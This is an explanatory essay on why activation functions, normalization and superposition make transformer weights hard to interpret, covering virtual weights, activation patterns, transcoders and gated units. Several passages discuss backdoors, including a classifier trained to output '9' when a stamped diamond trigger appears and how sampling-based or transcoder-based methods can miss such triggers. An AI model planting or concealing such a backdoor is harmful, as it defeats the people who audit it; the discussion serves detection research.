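# Why activation functions, normalization and superposition make a neural network's weights hard to read

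## What it means to read a computation from weights, and where it works

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets the weights through repeated small corrections, so no one writes down the procedure they carry out. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover that procedure. Most of its methods run a network on chosen inputs and record the numbers computed inside it. Another approach works from the weights alone, as a programmer can read source code without running it. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the goal of this approach as an account of the network's computation that does not depend on context.

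Researchers can give such an account for some very small language models. Four things make this hard in large transformers, the networks behind current chatbots. MLP layers apply a nonlinear function, normalization layers rescale every vector by an amount that depends on the input, overlapping features create unintended connections, and the number of routes through the network multiplies with depth.

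### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. An embedding matrix, $W_E$, turns each token into a vector of a few hundred numbers in small models and tens of thousands in the largest. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds its output to.

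Attention layers alternate with MLP layers. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number (a neuron), and multiplies by a second matrix. A normalization layer usually rescales the vector before each layer reads it. At the end, an unembedding matrix, $W_U$, converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results.

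Layers read from the residual stream by matrix multiplication and write to it only by addition. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its method for reading weights on this structure.

### Why tests on inputs are not enough

An explanation checked on a sample of inputs may fail on other inputs, as backdoors show. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on photographs of house numbers, then continued training with a small black diamond stamped on a tenth of the images and those images labelled "9". Comparing the network's outputs on clean images before and after this further training misses the change, because the new mechanism is active only when the diamond is present. *Weight Oracles* (2026), which trains language models to interpret the weights of other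 networks, similarly argues that methods based on internal activity cannot reveal a hidden behaviour unless the investigator already knows which inputs to try.

A correct account of a mechanism can predict behaviour on inputs nobody has tried. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In one of them, they traced the circuit that determines whether the network closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all preceding tokens, so the signal should fade as the list grows. As predicted, the network failed on longer lists, and so did ordinary transformers of similar ability. The prediction came from the circuit's structure, but the researchers used task data to find the circuit, so this was not a reading from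 weights alone.

Another weakness of input tests is that several incompatible explanations can pass them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every sub-network, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, there were about 536 consistent ways to label the neurons of each sub-network as logic gates. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where each could be implemented. Both algorithms fitted, in 159 minimal placements altogether, and every placement passed its intervention tests perfectly. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to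 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once lowered the count, so networks trained on more tasks may be less ambiguous, though the effect levelled off after four gates.

The problem also appears in a real language model. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, applied one circuit-finding tool to GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, on the standard task of completing a sentence with the right person's name. Mahale varied only settings that published work had already used. Across the 7,561 combinations that produced a usable result, the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. The most common conclusion was that the behaviour is in the early layers, and the next most common was that it is in the late layers. Circuits of equal size still agreed with one another more than random ones did, so they were not noise. The study covers only one model and one task.

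*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result about intervention tests, in which a researcher swaps internal values between two inputs and checks whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. This requires a translation between the network's internal vectors and the algorithm's variables. If the translation can be any invertible function, then under mild assumptions every network matches every algorithm. Even language models with random weights reached 100% on the test. Allowing only linear translations removes the problem, but it assumes that networks store information linearly.

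Better tests are one possible response. *Position* (2026) recommends checking an explanation on shifted inputs that keep the supposed mechanism intact but break the shortcuts that might imitate it. This rules out many wrong explanations, but someone still has to think of the right shift. The weights determine the output for every input, so a statement that follows from them also holds for inputs that no tester thought of.

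### A model that is a single table

The simplest case has no layers at all. The model embeds the present token and immediately unembeds it, so its logits are

$$T = W_U W_E .$$

The product has one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Each entry is the score the model gives to one possible next token after one possible current token.

Take a vocabulary of three tokens, "New", "York" and "City", and a residual stream of two numbers. Let the embeddings be (2, 0) for "New", (0, 2) for "York" and (−1, −1) for "City". Let the unembedding vectors be (−1, −1) for "New", (1, 0) for "York" and (0, 1) for "City". The score of "York" after "New" is then 1×2 + 0×0 = 2. The other eight scores come out in the same way:

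| Present token | Score for "New" | Score for "York" | Score for "City" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "New" | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| "York" | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| "City" | 2 | −1 | −1 |

After "New", the softmax function gives "York" a probability of about 87%. The nine numbers fully determine what the model does on every possible input. Each of the original twelve numbers means little on its own, but the products are meaningful because they connect things a person can recognise, in this case one word and the next.

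A model of this kind can at best learn how often one token follows another. The same product remains as a term in the equations of every larger transformer, because a token's embedding also passes directly through the residual stream to the unembedding. Elhage and colleagues observe that in trained models this term often supplies pairs that general grammar does not cover, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

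### Adding attention

An attention head does two separable things. Its attention pattern determines how much the present position takes from each earlier position (and from itself), as a set of non-negative fractions that add up to 1. What the head then moves depends on two matrices, a value matrix $W_V$ that reads from the residual stream and an output matrix $W_O$ that writes to it. Write $W_{OV}$ for their product, $A_{ij}$ for the fraction that position $i$ takes from position $j$, and $t_j$ for the token at position $j$ (as a column of zeros with a single 1). The logits of a model with one attention layer and no MLP layer are

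$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, \big(W_U W_{OV} W_E\big)\, t_j .$$

With the fractions $A_{ij}$ held fixed, this is a sum of matrix products. The first term is the table from the layerless model. Each head adds a table of the same size, which shows how reading a given earlier token changes the score of every possible next token.

Give the three-token model one head with

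$$W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its table $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ is:

| Token that the head reads | Effect on "New" | Effect on "York" | Effect on "City" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "New" | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| "York" | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| "City" | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Every token raises its own score most, so this is a copying head. Suppose the text so far is "City New" and the head takes half from each position. Calculating the score for "York" takes three look-ups and an addition. It is 2 from the direct table, plus half of 0, plus half of −2, which makes 1. The same calculation gives −0.5 for both "New" and "City".

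Elhage and colleagues read computations from the weights of real one-layer models that had no MLP layers, leaving normalization out of the equations. They measured copying by the eigenvalues of each head's table, where a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own scores. By that measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were mainly copying. The tables also revealed model errors that would have been hard to find by testing. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because one table determines where the head reads, another determines what it writes, and neither contains all three words.

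They applied the method to two-layer models, where a head can use the output of an earlier head, and found induction heads. These heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Their matrix products had the strongly positive eigenvalues that matching and copying require. The heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, which don't resemble ordinary text.

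Even for one layer, a complete description can be hard to grasp. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each head's table has roughly 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare the result to understanding a giant linear regression, where the procedure is clear but nobody can hold it all in mind. Their models also lacked MLP layers, which contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

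The attention pattern depends on the input. For each pair of tokens the head computes a score, and in a one-layer model these scores also come from a fixed table, $W_E^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K W_E$, where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are two further weight matrices. The softmax function then converts the scores into fractions, so each token's fraction depends on the scores of all the others. Suppose that from the position of "New" the toy head gives scores of −0.5 to "City", −0.5 to "New" and 1.5 to "York". In the text "City New", each of the two tokens gets a fraction of 0.5. In "York City New", "York" gets about 0.79 and the other two get about 0.11 each. The effect of "City" on the prediction has dropped by almost four fifths, although its score and its row in the table haven't changed.

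### Virtual weights, features and superposition

The tables above are examples of virtual weights. A virtual weight is the strength of the direct connection between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and we calculate it by multiplying the matrices between them. If an early layer writes with the matrix $W_O^{1}$ and a later layer reads with $W_I^{2}$, the virtual weights between them are the entries of $W_I^{2} W_O^{1}$, however many layers lie in between.

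Besides being easier to read than single matrices, products of this kind are more informative because they stay the same when the residual stream is rotated. If we apply any rotation $R$ to the output of every matrix that writes to the stream, and build $R^{-1}$ into every matrix that reads from it, the entries of $W_E$ and $W_U$ can change completely, but the network's outputs do not. The product also stays the same, since $W_U R^{-1} R\, W_E = W_U W_E$.

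In larger models, the useful endpoints are often features instead of tokens or neurons. A feature is a direction in a network's internal vectors that stands for one interpretable property of the input, such as being French text. The further a vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. In superposition, a network stores more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. The virtual weights between features then overlap too, and some large ones serve no purpose. For example, Turner, Wu and Batson found a large virtual weight from the token "IN" to "utions", a sequence that never occurs in their model's training text.

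Virtual weights between features are more trustworthy for some features than for others. *Circuit Insights* (2025) compared strong weight-based connections with the connections that were active on the prompt "The team completed all". Some connections were in both groups. For one feature, however, the tokens with the strongest virtual weights were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which have no evident relation to what the feature does. On the prompt, the word "all" contributed most to that feature.

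### Three strengths of claim

Statements based on weights differ in how much they promise, and the difference decides what each obstacle in a large transformer costs.

An **input-independent claim**, such as the three-token table, follows from the weights and holds for every input. Such a claim need not give exact outputs, and it can hold even when the attention pattern depends on the input. In the toy model with its copying head, suppose the present token is "New". The direct table puts "York" 2 points ahead of "City". The head adds a weighted average of its effects on that gap, which are 0 for reading "New", 2 for reading "York" and −1 for reading "City". That average is at least −1 for any attention pattern, so "York" outscores "City" by at least 1 point after "New" in every text. "York" does not always outscore "New", however. When the text is just the word "New", the head can read only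 that word, and "New" scores 2 points while "York" scores 0.

A **conditional claim** is exact once we know certain quantities computed from the input, such as which neurons are on, the normalization scale or the attention pattern. The attention-only expansion is one example, and *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) showed that full-sized models allow such claims too. Golden ran Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and other open models on a given text and froze the attention patterns, the normalization scales and the nonlinear part of each MLP layer at the values they took. The result was a linear map from the input embeddings to the output that reproduced the model's output with a relative error of about one in a million.

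However, the map is valid only for that text, not even for nearby inputs, and every new text requires a new set of matrices, one for each input token. Some conditional claims are therefore much more useful than others. In the one-layer attention model, the same tables apply to every text and only the fractions change, whereas Golden's matrices combine the weights with the frozen values, so none of them can be reused for another text. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) also works one prompt at a time. It replaces the MLP layers with a more interpretable substitute trained to imitate them, and draws a graph of the steps the substitute takes on the prompt.

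An **average claim** is true on average over a stated distribution of inputs. Researchers usually estimate the average by running the network on a sample of text, but for some networks they can calculate it from the weights by algebra. Consider two one-input functions, $ax^2$ and $bx^2$, with $x$ drawn from a standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Their average squared difference is $3(a-b)^2$, because the average of $x^4$ is 3. If this is zero, then $a = b$ and the two functions agree everywhere. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues extend the idea to whole networks built only from additions and multiplications. They use the weights to compute a similarity score that equals 1 exactly when two networks compute the same function up to a positive factor. The score registered their backdoor without any stamped images. They do not think that standard networks allow an equally tractable measure.

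A small average difference guarantees much less than an average difference of zero. If $a$ and $b$ differ by 0.01, the two functions differ by 0.01 at $x = 1$ and by 100 at $x = 100$, but the Gaussian distribution practically never produces $x = 100$, so the large difference there barely affects the average. Averages over text have the same limitation, and a trigger phrase that is absent from the text does not affect them at all.

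## How an activation function makes a neuron's weights depend on the input

In an attention-only transformer, chains of matrices can be multiplied together into fixed tables. An MLP layer's two matrices can't be combined this way because the layer applies a nonlinear activation function between them.

### The activation pattern

The simplest activation function in common use is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Many layers also add constants, called biases, that shift the point at which each neuron turns on. Without them, an MLP layer with ReLU computes

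$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{out}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{in}\,x).$$

ReLU either keeps a neuron's number or deletes it, which is the same as multiplying it by 1 or by 0. If we put these ones and zeros on the diagonal of a matrix $D(x)$, the layer becomes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{out}\,D(x)\,W_{in}\,x .$$

The diagonal of $D(x)$ is the activation pattern, the record of which neurons are on and which are off for the input $x$.

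An entry of the product $W_{out}W_{in}$ is a virtual weight through the layer only if every neuron is always on, because the product leaves out $D(x)$. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) explains that a GPT-2 MLP layer with no activation function would reduce to this matrix plus a constant.

A layer with two inputs, two neurons and one output shows how far the product can mislead:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

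One neuron reads the sum of the inputs and the other reads their difference. The weight product for $x_1$ is $1\times1 + (-1)\times1 = 0$, and for $x_2$ it is $1\times1 + (-1)\times(-1) = 2$. According to the product, then, $x_1$ has no effect on the output. The actual effects depend on which neurons are on:

| Neurons that are on | Example input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Output | Effect of $x_1$ | Effect of $x_2$ |
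|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (−3, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum neuron only | (1, 3) | $x_1 + x_2 = 4$ | +1 | +1 |
| Difference neuron only | (1, −3) | $-x_1 + x_2 = -4$ | −1 | +1 |
| Both | (3, 1) | $2x_2 = 2$ | 0 | +2 |

The product gives the right effects for both $x_1$ and $x_2$ only in the last row. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard Gaussian variables, each row applies to a quarter of all input pairs. The average effect of $x_1$ is then zero, which matches the product, but $x_1$ changes the output for half of the pairs.

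Some claims still hold for every input. The slope of ReLU is always between 0 and 1, and the numbers that the two neurons receive differ by $2x_2$, so the output lies between 0 and $2x_2$ for any $x_1$. This is a range, whereas the product seemed to give an exact number.

### How many patterns there are

If the number of patterns were small, a researcher could write down one matrix for each and have a complete description of the layer. Each neuron divides the space of inputs along a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), with the neuron on at one side and off at the other. Together the boundaries cut the space into regions, one for each pattern that can occur. The largest possible number of regions for $m$ neurons in $d$ dimensions is

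$$N(m,d) = \sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{m}{i}.$$

For two neurons in two dimensions this is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, as in the table. For three neurons it is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, one fewer than the eight conceivable combinations, because three straight lines cannot cut a plane into eight pieces. With at least as many dimensions as neurons, all $2^m$ combinations can occur. With many more neurons than dimensions, the number grows roughly as $m^d/d!$. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, note that randomly placed boundaries reach the maximum, so the maximum is not a rare worst case for a single layer.

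GPT-2 small has a residual stream of 768 dimensions and 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. For a ReLU layer of that size, the formula gives a number with about 750 digits. (Neighbouring patterns occasionally produce the same linear map. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) found six definitions of a "linear region" in use, so published counts do not always measure the same thing.)

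When ReLU layers are stacked, the maximum number of linear regions grows exponentially with depth. Hanin and Rolnick proved that, under mild conditions on the weights, the average over random weights is much lower. It is at most about the total number of neurons raised to the power of the input dimension, however the neurons are divided into layers. For a network with three layers of 32 neurons and two-dimensional inputs, the estimate is $96^2/2 = 4{,}608$ regions. When Hanin and Rolnick trained such networks to memorise random labels for points in a plane, a task on which extra regions should help, the number of regions rose only to a small multiple of its starting value.

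These results are less helpful for transformers than the title suggests, because the input dimension is the exponent in the estimate. The estimate is a few thousand for two input dimensions, but it is again astronomical for the hundreds of dimensions in a residual stream.

The inputs a network receives reach only a tiny fraction of these regions, but that can still be a large number. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) counted the activation patterns in a two-layer ReLU transformer with only 104,448 parameters, trained to track nested brackets of three types. Each MLP layer has 256 neurons and reads a 64-dimensional residual stream, which allows around $10^{61}$ patterns. In 220,738 samples, McCann found 67,313 distinct patterns in the earlier MLP layer and 145,834 in the later one. More samples could only raise these counts. Each pattern in the later layer covered only 1.5 samples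 on average, so a catalogue with one matrix per pattern would be nearly as long as the list of samples. Proving that a property holds for every input may, in the worst case, require checking every pattern that can occur.

In one respect the count exaggerates the difficulty. The matrix for any pattern is a sum of simple pieces, one for each neuron that is on:

$$W_{out}\,D(x)\,W_{in} = \sum_{k\ \text{on}} w^{out}_k \,\big(w^{in}_k\big)^{\top}.$$

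Here $w^{in}_k$ is the direction that neuron $k$ reads and $w^{out}_k$ is the direction it writes. All the matrices of McCann's later layer are therefore combinations of the same 256 pieces. If each neuron stood for one recognisable property, a researcher could describe the 256 pieces and ignore the catalogue. The researcher would also have to describe when each neuron turns on, but a single vector of weights determines that. But in language models, single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things.

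### Smooth activation functions

GPT-2 uses a smooth version of ReLU called GELU, which multiplies a neuron's number $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a draw from a standard Gaussian distribution falls below $z$. The multiplier is 0.84 at 1 and 0.16 at −1. Far from zero, GELU is almost the same as ReLU, with a multiplier of 0.999 at 3 and 0.001 at −3.

The formula $W_{out}\,D(x)\,W_{in}\,x$ still holds, but the diagonal of $D(x)$ now contains fractions that vary continuously with the input. The finite list of patterns disappears, and in general every input has its own matrix. (Gated units, which replace the plain activation function in models such as Llama 3, multiply in a second reading of the input as well.)

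In a ReLU layer without biases, multiplying the matrix $W_{out}D(x)W_{in}$ by $x$ gives the output, and the matrix's entries also give the output's response to a small change in $x$. With GELU, the matrix still reproduces the output, but it no longer gives that response, because changing $x$ also changes the multipliers in $D(x)$.

If the two-neuron example uses GELU instead of ReLU, then at the input (3, 1) the neurons receive 4 and 2, and their multipliers are 0.99997 and 0.97725. With the multipliers frozen at these values, the effect of $x_1$ is the difference between them, about +0.023, and the effect of $x_2$ is their sum, about 1.977. This frozen map gives exactly the layer's output at (3, 1), about 2.045, but it has the wrong sign for the effect of $x_1$ there. When $x_1$ increases to 3.1, the frozen map's output rises to 2.048, while the layer's output falls to 2.037.

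### An exact linear map for each input

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) refined the method of freezing every input-dependent factor and tested it on whole language models as large as Qwen 3 14B. At higher numerical precision, the relative error fell below $10^{-13}$. Only rounding error remains at that level, so for a given text the linear map is exactly equivalent to the model.

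Golden also tried the ordinary matrix of slopes, which does include changes in the multipliers. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", it did not come close to reproducing the output. Golden calls the frozen map "pointwise" linear, whereas the maps of ReLU networks are piecewise linear, meaning that one matrix is valid throughout a region of inputs. Golden considers the lack of such regions less serious for language models, because their inputs are sequences of whole tokens and never fall between the points that tokens occupy. Even so, replacing a single token changes the matrices.

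A matrix that exactly reproduces a network's output for one input is also weak evidence about how the network works. For any nonzero input $x$ and any output $y$, the matrix $y\,x^{\top}/\lVert x\rVert^2$ turns $x$ into $y$ exactly, however the network computed $y$. Golden's matrices do contain more information than this. In Qwen 3 14B, for example, the strongest components of the matrices for later layers corresponded to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit".

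Golden also applied a matrix to a text other than the one it was computed on. It mixed a matrix computed on "The Golden Gate" into a middle layer of Qwen 3 8B, which led the model to continue "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden presents this as a pilot result, with one example for each of three models. The result suggests that a frozen matrix can carry a concept from one text to another, but it doesn't support a claim about all inputs.

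### Features spread over many neurons

Because single neurons are hard to interpret, researchers look for features instead. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a small number of active features. The features it finds are often interpretable, but each typically combines many neurons.

This makes the missing activation pattern more damaging. Let $f$ be the direction of a feature that enters an MLP layer and $g$ the direction along which we measure a feature that leaves it. With the activation pattern held fixed, the strength of the connection from $f$ to $g$ is

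$$\sum_k \big(g \cdot w^{out}_k\big)\, D_k(x)\, \big(w^{in}_k \cdot f\big).$$

Each neuron that overlaps with both $f$ and $g$ contributes a term to the connection between them, but only when the neuron is on. Suppose 1,000 neurons take part, half with a term of +0.01 and half with −0.01. The weight product is zero, but the actual strength can be anything between −5 and +5, depending on which neurons are on, unless the weights rule out some combinations. Which neurons are on depends partly on the other features in the input, including ones unrelated to $f$ or $g$.

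*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes a practical consequence of this dependence on the input. Suppose an experiment on one input shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature. English surnames might also activate the later feature, and Polish surnames might not activate it on another input. Averaging the results over many inputs gives a general tendency but loses information about individual inputs.

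### Transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues replace the MLP layer with a transcoder, a wider layer trained to imitate it with few neurons active at a time. Each neuron of the transcoder is a feature. For an MLP input $x$, the transcoder computes

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{dec}\,z(x) + b_{dec}.$$

Feature $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$, which is a row of $W_{enc}$ and determines how strongly the feature activates. It also has a decoder vector $d_i$, the column of $W_{dec}$ that it adds to the residual stream when active. Training minimises

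$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i(x),$$

where the first term penalises differences from the original layer's output and the second penalises activity. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

With transcoders in two layers, the direct contribution of feature $i$ in the earlier layer to the input of feature $j$ in the later one is

$$z_i(x)\;\big(d_i \cdot e_j\big).$$

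The dot product $d_i \cdot e_j$ depends only on the weights. It is a virtual weight like those in an attention-only model, because only the residual stream lies between the two features. The activation $z_i(x)$ depends on the input, and so does whether feature $j$ turns on.

Suppose the virtual weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$ is 0.5, feature $i$ has an activation of 3 and feature $j$ has a bias of −2. Feature $i$ contributes 1.5, so $j$ is 0.5 below its threshold and stays off. If another feature contributes 1 more, $j$ turns on with an activation of 0.5. The virtual weight is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine by itself whether $j$ turns on. But under this formula, because the weight is positive, feature $i$'s direct contribution pushes $j$ towards activation whenever $i$ is active.

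The same formula applies to the original neurons, since they also read from and write to the residual stream. The transcoder's advantage is that its features are interpretable and few are active at once. Dunefsky and colleagues tested interpretability on Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, by inspecting 50 random transcoder features and 50 sparse autoencoder features without knowing which were which. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the sparse autoencoder features interpretable.

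Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by the embedding matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Dunefsky and colleagues call these scores a de-embedding, and computing them requires no text. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of European surnames, mostly Polish ones.

To test such readings, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what nine randomly chosen features respond to without looking at any text that activates them. They could use the virtual weights and de-embeddings, and could compute activations on prompts whose words stayed hidden. For one feature, the strongest contributions on a hidden prompt came from a semicolon at the current position, preceded by a year, a surname and an opening bracket. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons between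 academic citations, and the texts that activate it confirmed this. They could interpret each contribution from the virtual weights, but they needed the activations on the hidden prompt to tell which contributions mattered there.

In another case, Dunefsky and colleagues found the relevant connections from the weights alone. GPT-2 small tends to complete "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a two-digit number above 37. They followed virtual weights back from the most relevant transcoder features in a late layer, through one attention head, to features in the first layer. Two-digit numbers were among the top tokens of those first-layer features, although they make up only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. A handful of transcoder features recovered most of the model's performance on this task, and many more of the original neurons were needed to match them. Even the complete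 transcoder did not recover all of the performance. The method also takes attention patterns as given and does not explain how the model computes them.

### Which features the weights can describe

Such case studies don't show how many features can be described in this way. *Circuit Insights* estimates this with WeightLens, a method that automatically writes descriptions of transcoder features in three language models. The method assumes that a virtual weight is meaningful only if it is far larger than the others, since many of the rest are noise. It also assumes that a token that defines a feature should activate it in any context, or with no context.

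WeightLens starts with the de-embedding and keeps only scores at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, depending on the model. It then finds features in earlier layers with unusually strong virtual weights to the feature under study, and adds the tokens that describe those features to the candidates. Finally, it feeds each candidate token to the model by itself and discards those that do not activate the feature under study.

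Searching earlier layers matters because many features receive little input directly from the embeddings. The feature whose top de-embedding tokens were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente" actually responds to the word "all". *Circuit Insights* found a very strong virtual weight to it from a feature two layers earlier, whose top tokens include "All", "all" and "ALL".

WeightLens produced a validated description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. These features mostly respond to particular tokens and are common in early layers. In Gemma and Llama, they become rare in the middle layers and somewhat more common again towards the end, where some connect a word to its usual continuation, as in "apologize for". Layer 12 of Gemma had the fewest features that could be explained from the weights, even though only about six of its features are active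 at a time. Most of that layer's features respond to very specific contexts, which a list of tokens cannot express.

Descriptions based on the texts that activate a feature were also worse for the features that WeightLens cannot describe, so some of the difficulty probably comes from the features themselves and not from the use of weights.

The descriptions WeightLens does give are usually right but incomplete. A language model graded the descriptions for Gemma on several scales from 0 to 1. In all ten layers examined, WeightLens scored higher than both activation-based methods on clarity, which measures whether text written from the description activates the feature, but lower on purity, which measures whether the feature is active only on matching text. In layer 10, its purity was 0.29, compared with 0.54 and 0.55 for the other methods.

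A WeightLens description can miss a feature's main role. One feature in Gemma's layer 3 responds chiefly to code that draws plots. Its virtual weights linked it to the tokens "receptor", "plots" and "plotted", but only "receptor" activated the feature by itself, so WeightLens discarded the two tokens related to plotting. However, the same check removed a spurious link between a feature for insects that live on plants and one for lists of frequently asked questions.

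The last step runs the model, so the percentages don't measure the share of features that researchers understand from weights alone. That step shows only that a token activates the feature when the token appears on its own. *Circuit Insights* assumes, without proving it, that the same token will activate the feature in every context.

### Same outputs, different mechanism

A more basic objection is that the virtual weights describe the transcoder, which could compute its outputs in a different way from the original layer. Training only makes its outputs resemble the layer's on a sample of text. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, constructs a case in which a transcoder reaches similar outputs in a different way.

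The transcoder is trained to imitate a layer that computes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input separately. Two ReLU neurons per coordinate do this exactly, since $|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$. When trained on random sparse inputs, the transcoder learns these neurons. Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear repeatedly in the training data. At a repetition rate of 5%, the transcoder developed an extra feature that activates on $p$ and outputs $p$. The original layer has no such mechanism and processes $p$ like any other input.

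The penalty on activity favours the memorised solution because that solution needs only one active feature to handle $p$, while the correct one needs three. Olah found that the strength of this effect depends on how often the input repeats multiplied by how heavily training penalises activity.

The substitute mechanism gives wrong outputs for inputs close to the one it memorised. In a simplified version, the extra feature computes $h = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and writes $h$ to each of the first three outputs, with all other features off. At (1, 1, 1) it gives (1, 1, 1), which is correct. At (0.9, 1, 1) the correct output is (0.9, 1, 1), but the feature gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). Its weights connect $x_1$ to the second and third outputs, connections that the original layer does not have.

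The objection limits what virtual weights between transcoder features can establish about the original model. A statement derived from them may hold for every input to the transcoder, but we can only claim that the transcoder matches the original model on average over the training text. If that text doesn't contain a backdoor's trigger phrase, even a perfect reading of the transcoder's weights could miss the backdoor.

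As a partial remedy, Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the original layer's slopes as well as its outputs. In the simplified case above, this would penalise the false dependence of the second output on $x_1$. In the toy model, it removed the memorised feature but left some of the correct features slightly distorted. Comparing complete slope matrices would take a great deal of compute in a real model, but comparing their effect on random vectors takes little and gives the same result on average.

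A transcoder can satisfy the slope condition with features that have large weights but are barely active, which defeats the condition's purpose. And in a model with superposition, some of the original slopes are by-products of overlapping features, so matching the slopes perfectly may be undesirable. Olah describes the note as preliminary and asks readers to treat its claims with low confidence. The memorised feature still shows that accurate outputs do not guarantee the right mechanism.

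Olah points out that a transcoder for a single layer is limited in how far it can depart from the model's original mechanism, because it must match the model's internal state after every layer using only one nonlinear step. Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers at once, can depart further. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines them in a small model of logical operations whose true mechanism is known. There, a cross-layer transcoder can replace several successive steps of computation with a sum of one-step computations that matches the model's behaviour.

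## Gated units, and what a purely quadratic layer gains

The neurons described so far take one reading of their input. Most current open language models instead use gated units, which take two readings and multiply them. The most common type is SwiGLU, which *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the default in modern large language models. The Llama, Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Yi families use SwiGLU, and Gemma uses a close relative called GeGLU.

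### Two readings and an output of either sign

Each neuron in a SwiGLU layer has three weight vectors and adds

$$\text{Swish}(w_{gate}\cdot x)\,(w_{in}\cdot x)\,w_{out}$$

to the residual stream, where $x$ is the vector that the layer receives after normalization. The Swish function, $z/(1+e^{-z})$, is a smooth version of ReLU, much like GELU. For negative $z$ it is slightly negative, with a minimum of about −0.28. GeGLU has the same formula with GELU in place of Swish.

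The number that multiplies $w_{out}$ is the neuron's activation. A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, so the neuron either adds its output vector or does nothing. A SwiGLU neuron can also subtract its output vector:

| Gate reading $w_{gate}\cdot x$ | Input reading $w_{in}\cdot x$ | Swish of the gate reading | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | +5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 |
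| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 |
| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | +0.54 |

A researcher who knows what $w_{out}$ stands for therefore doesn't yet know whether the neuron promotes or suppresses it. Unlike in a ReLU neuron, reversing the signs of both $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ leaves the output unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. The sign of $w_{out}$ therefore has meaning only relative to $w_{in}$.

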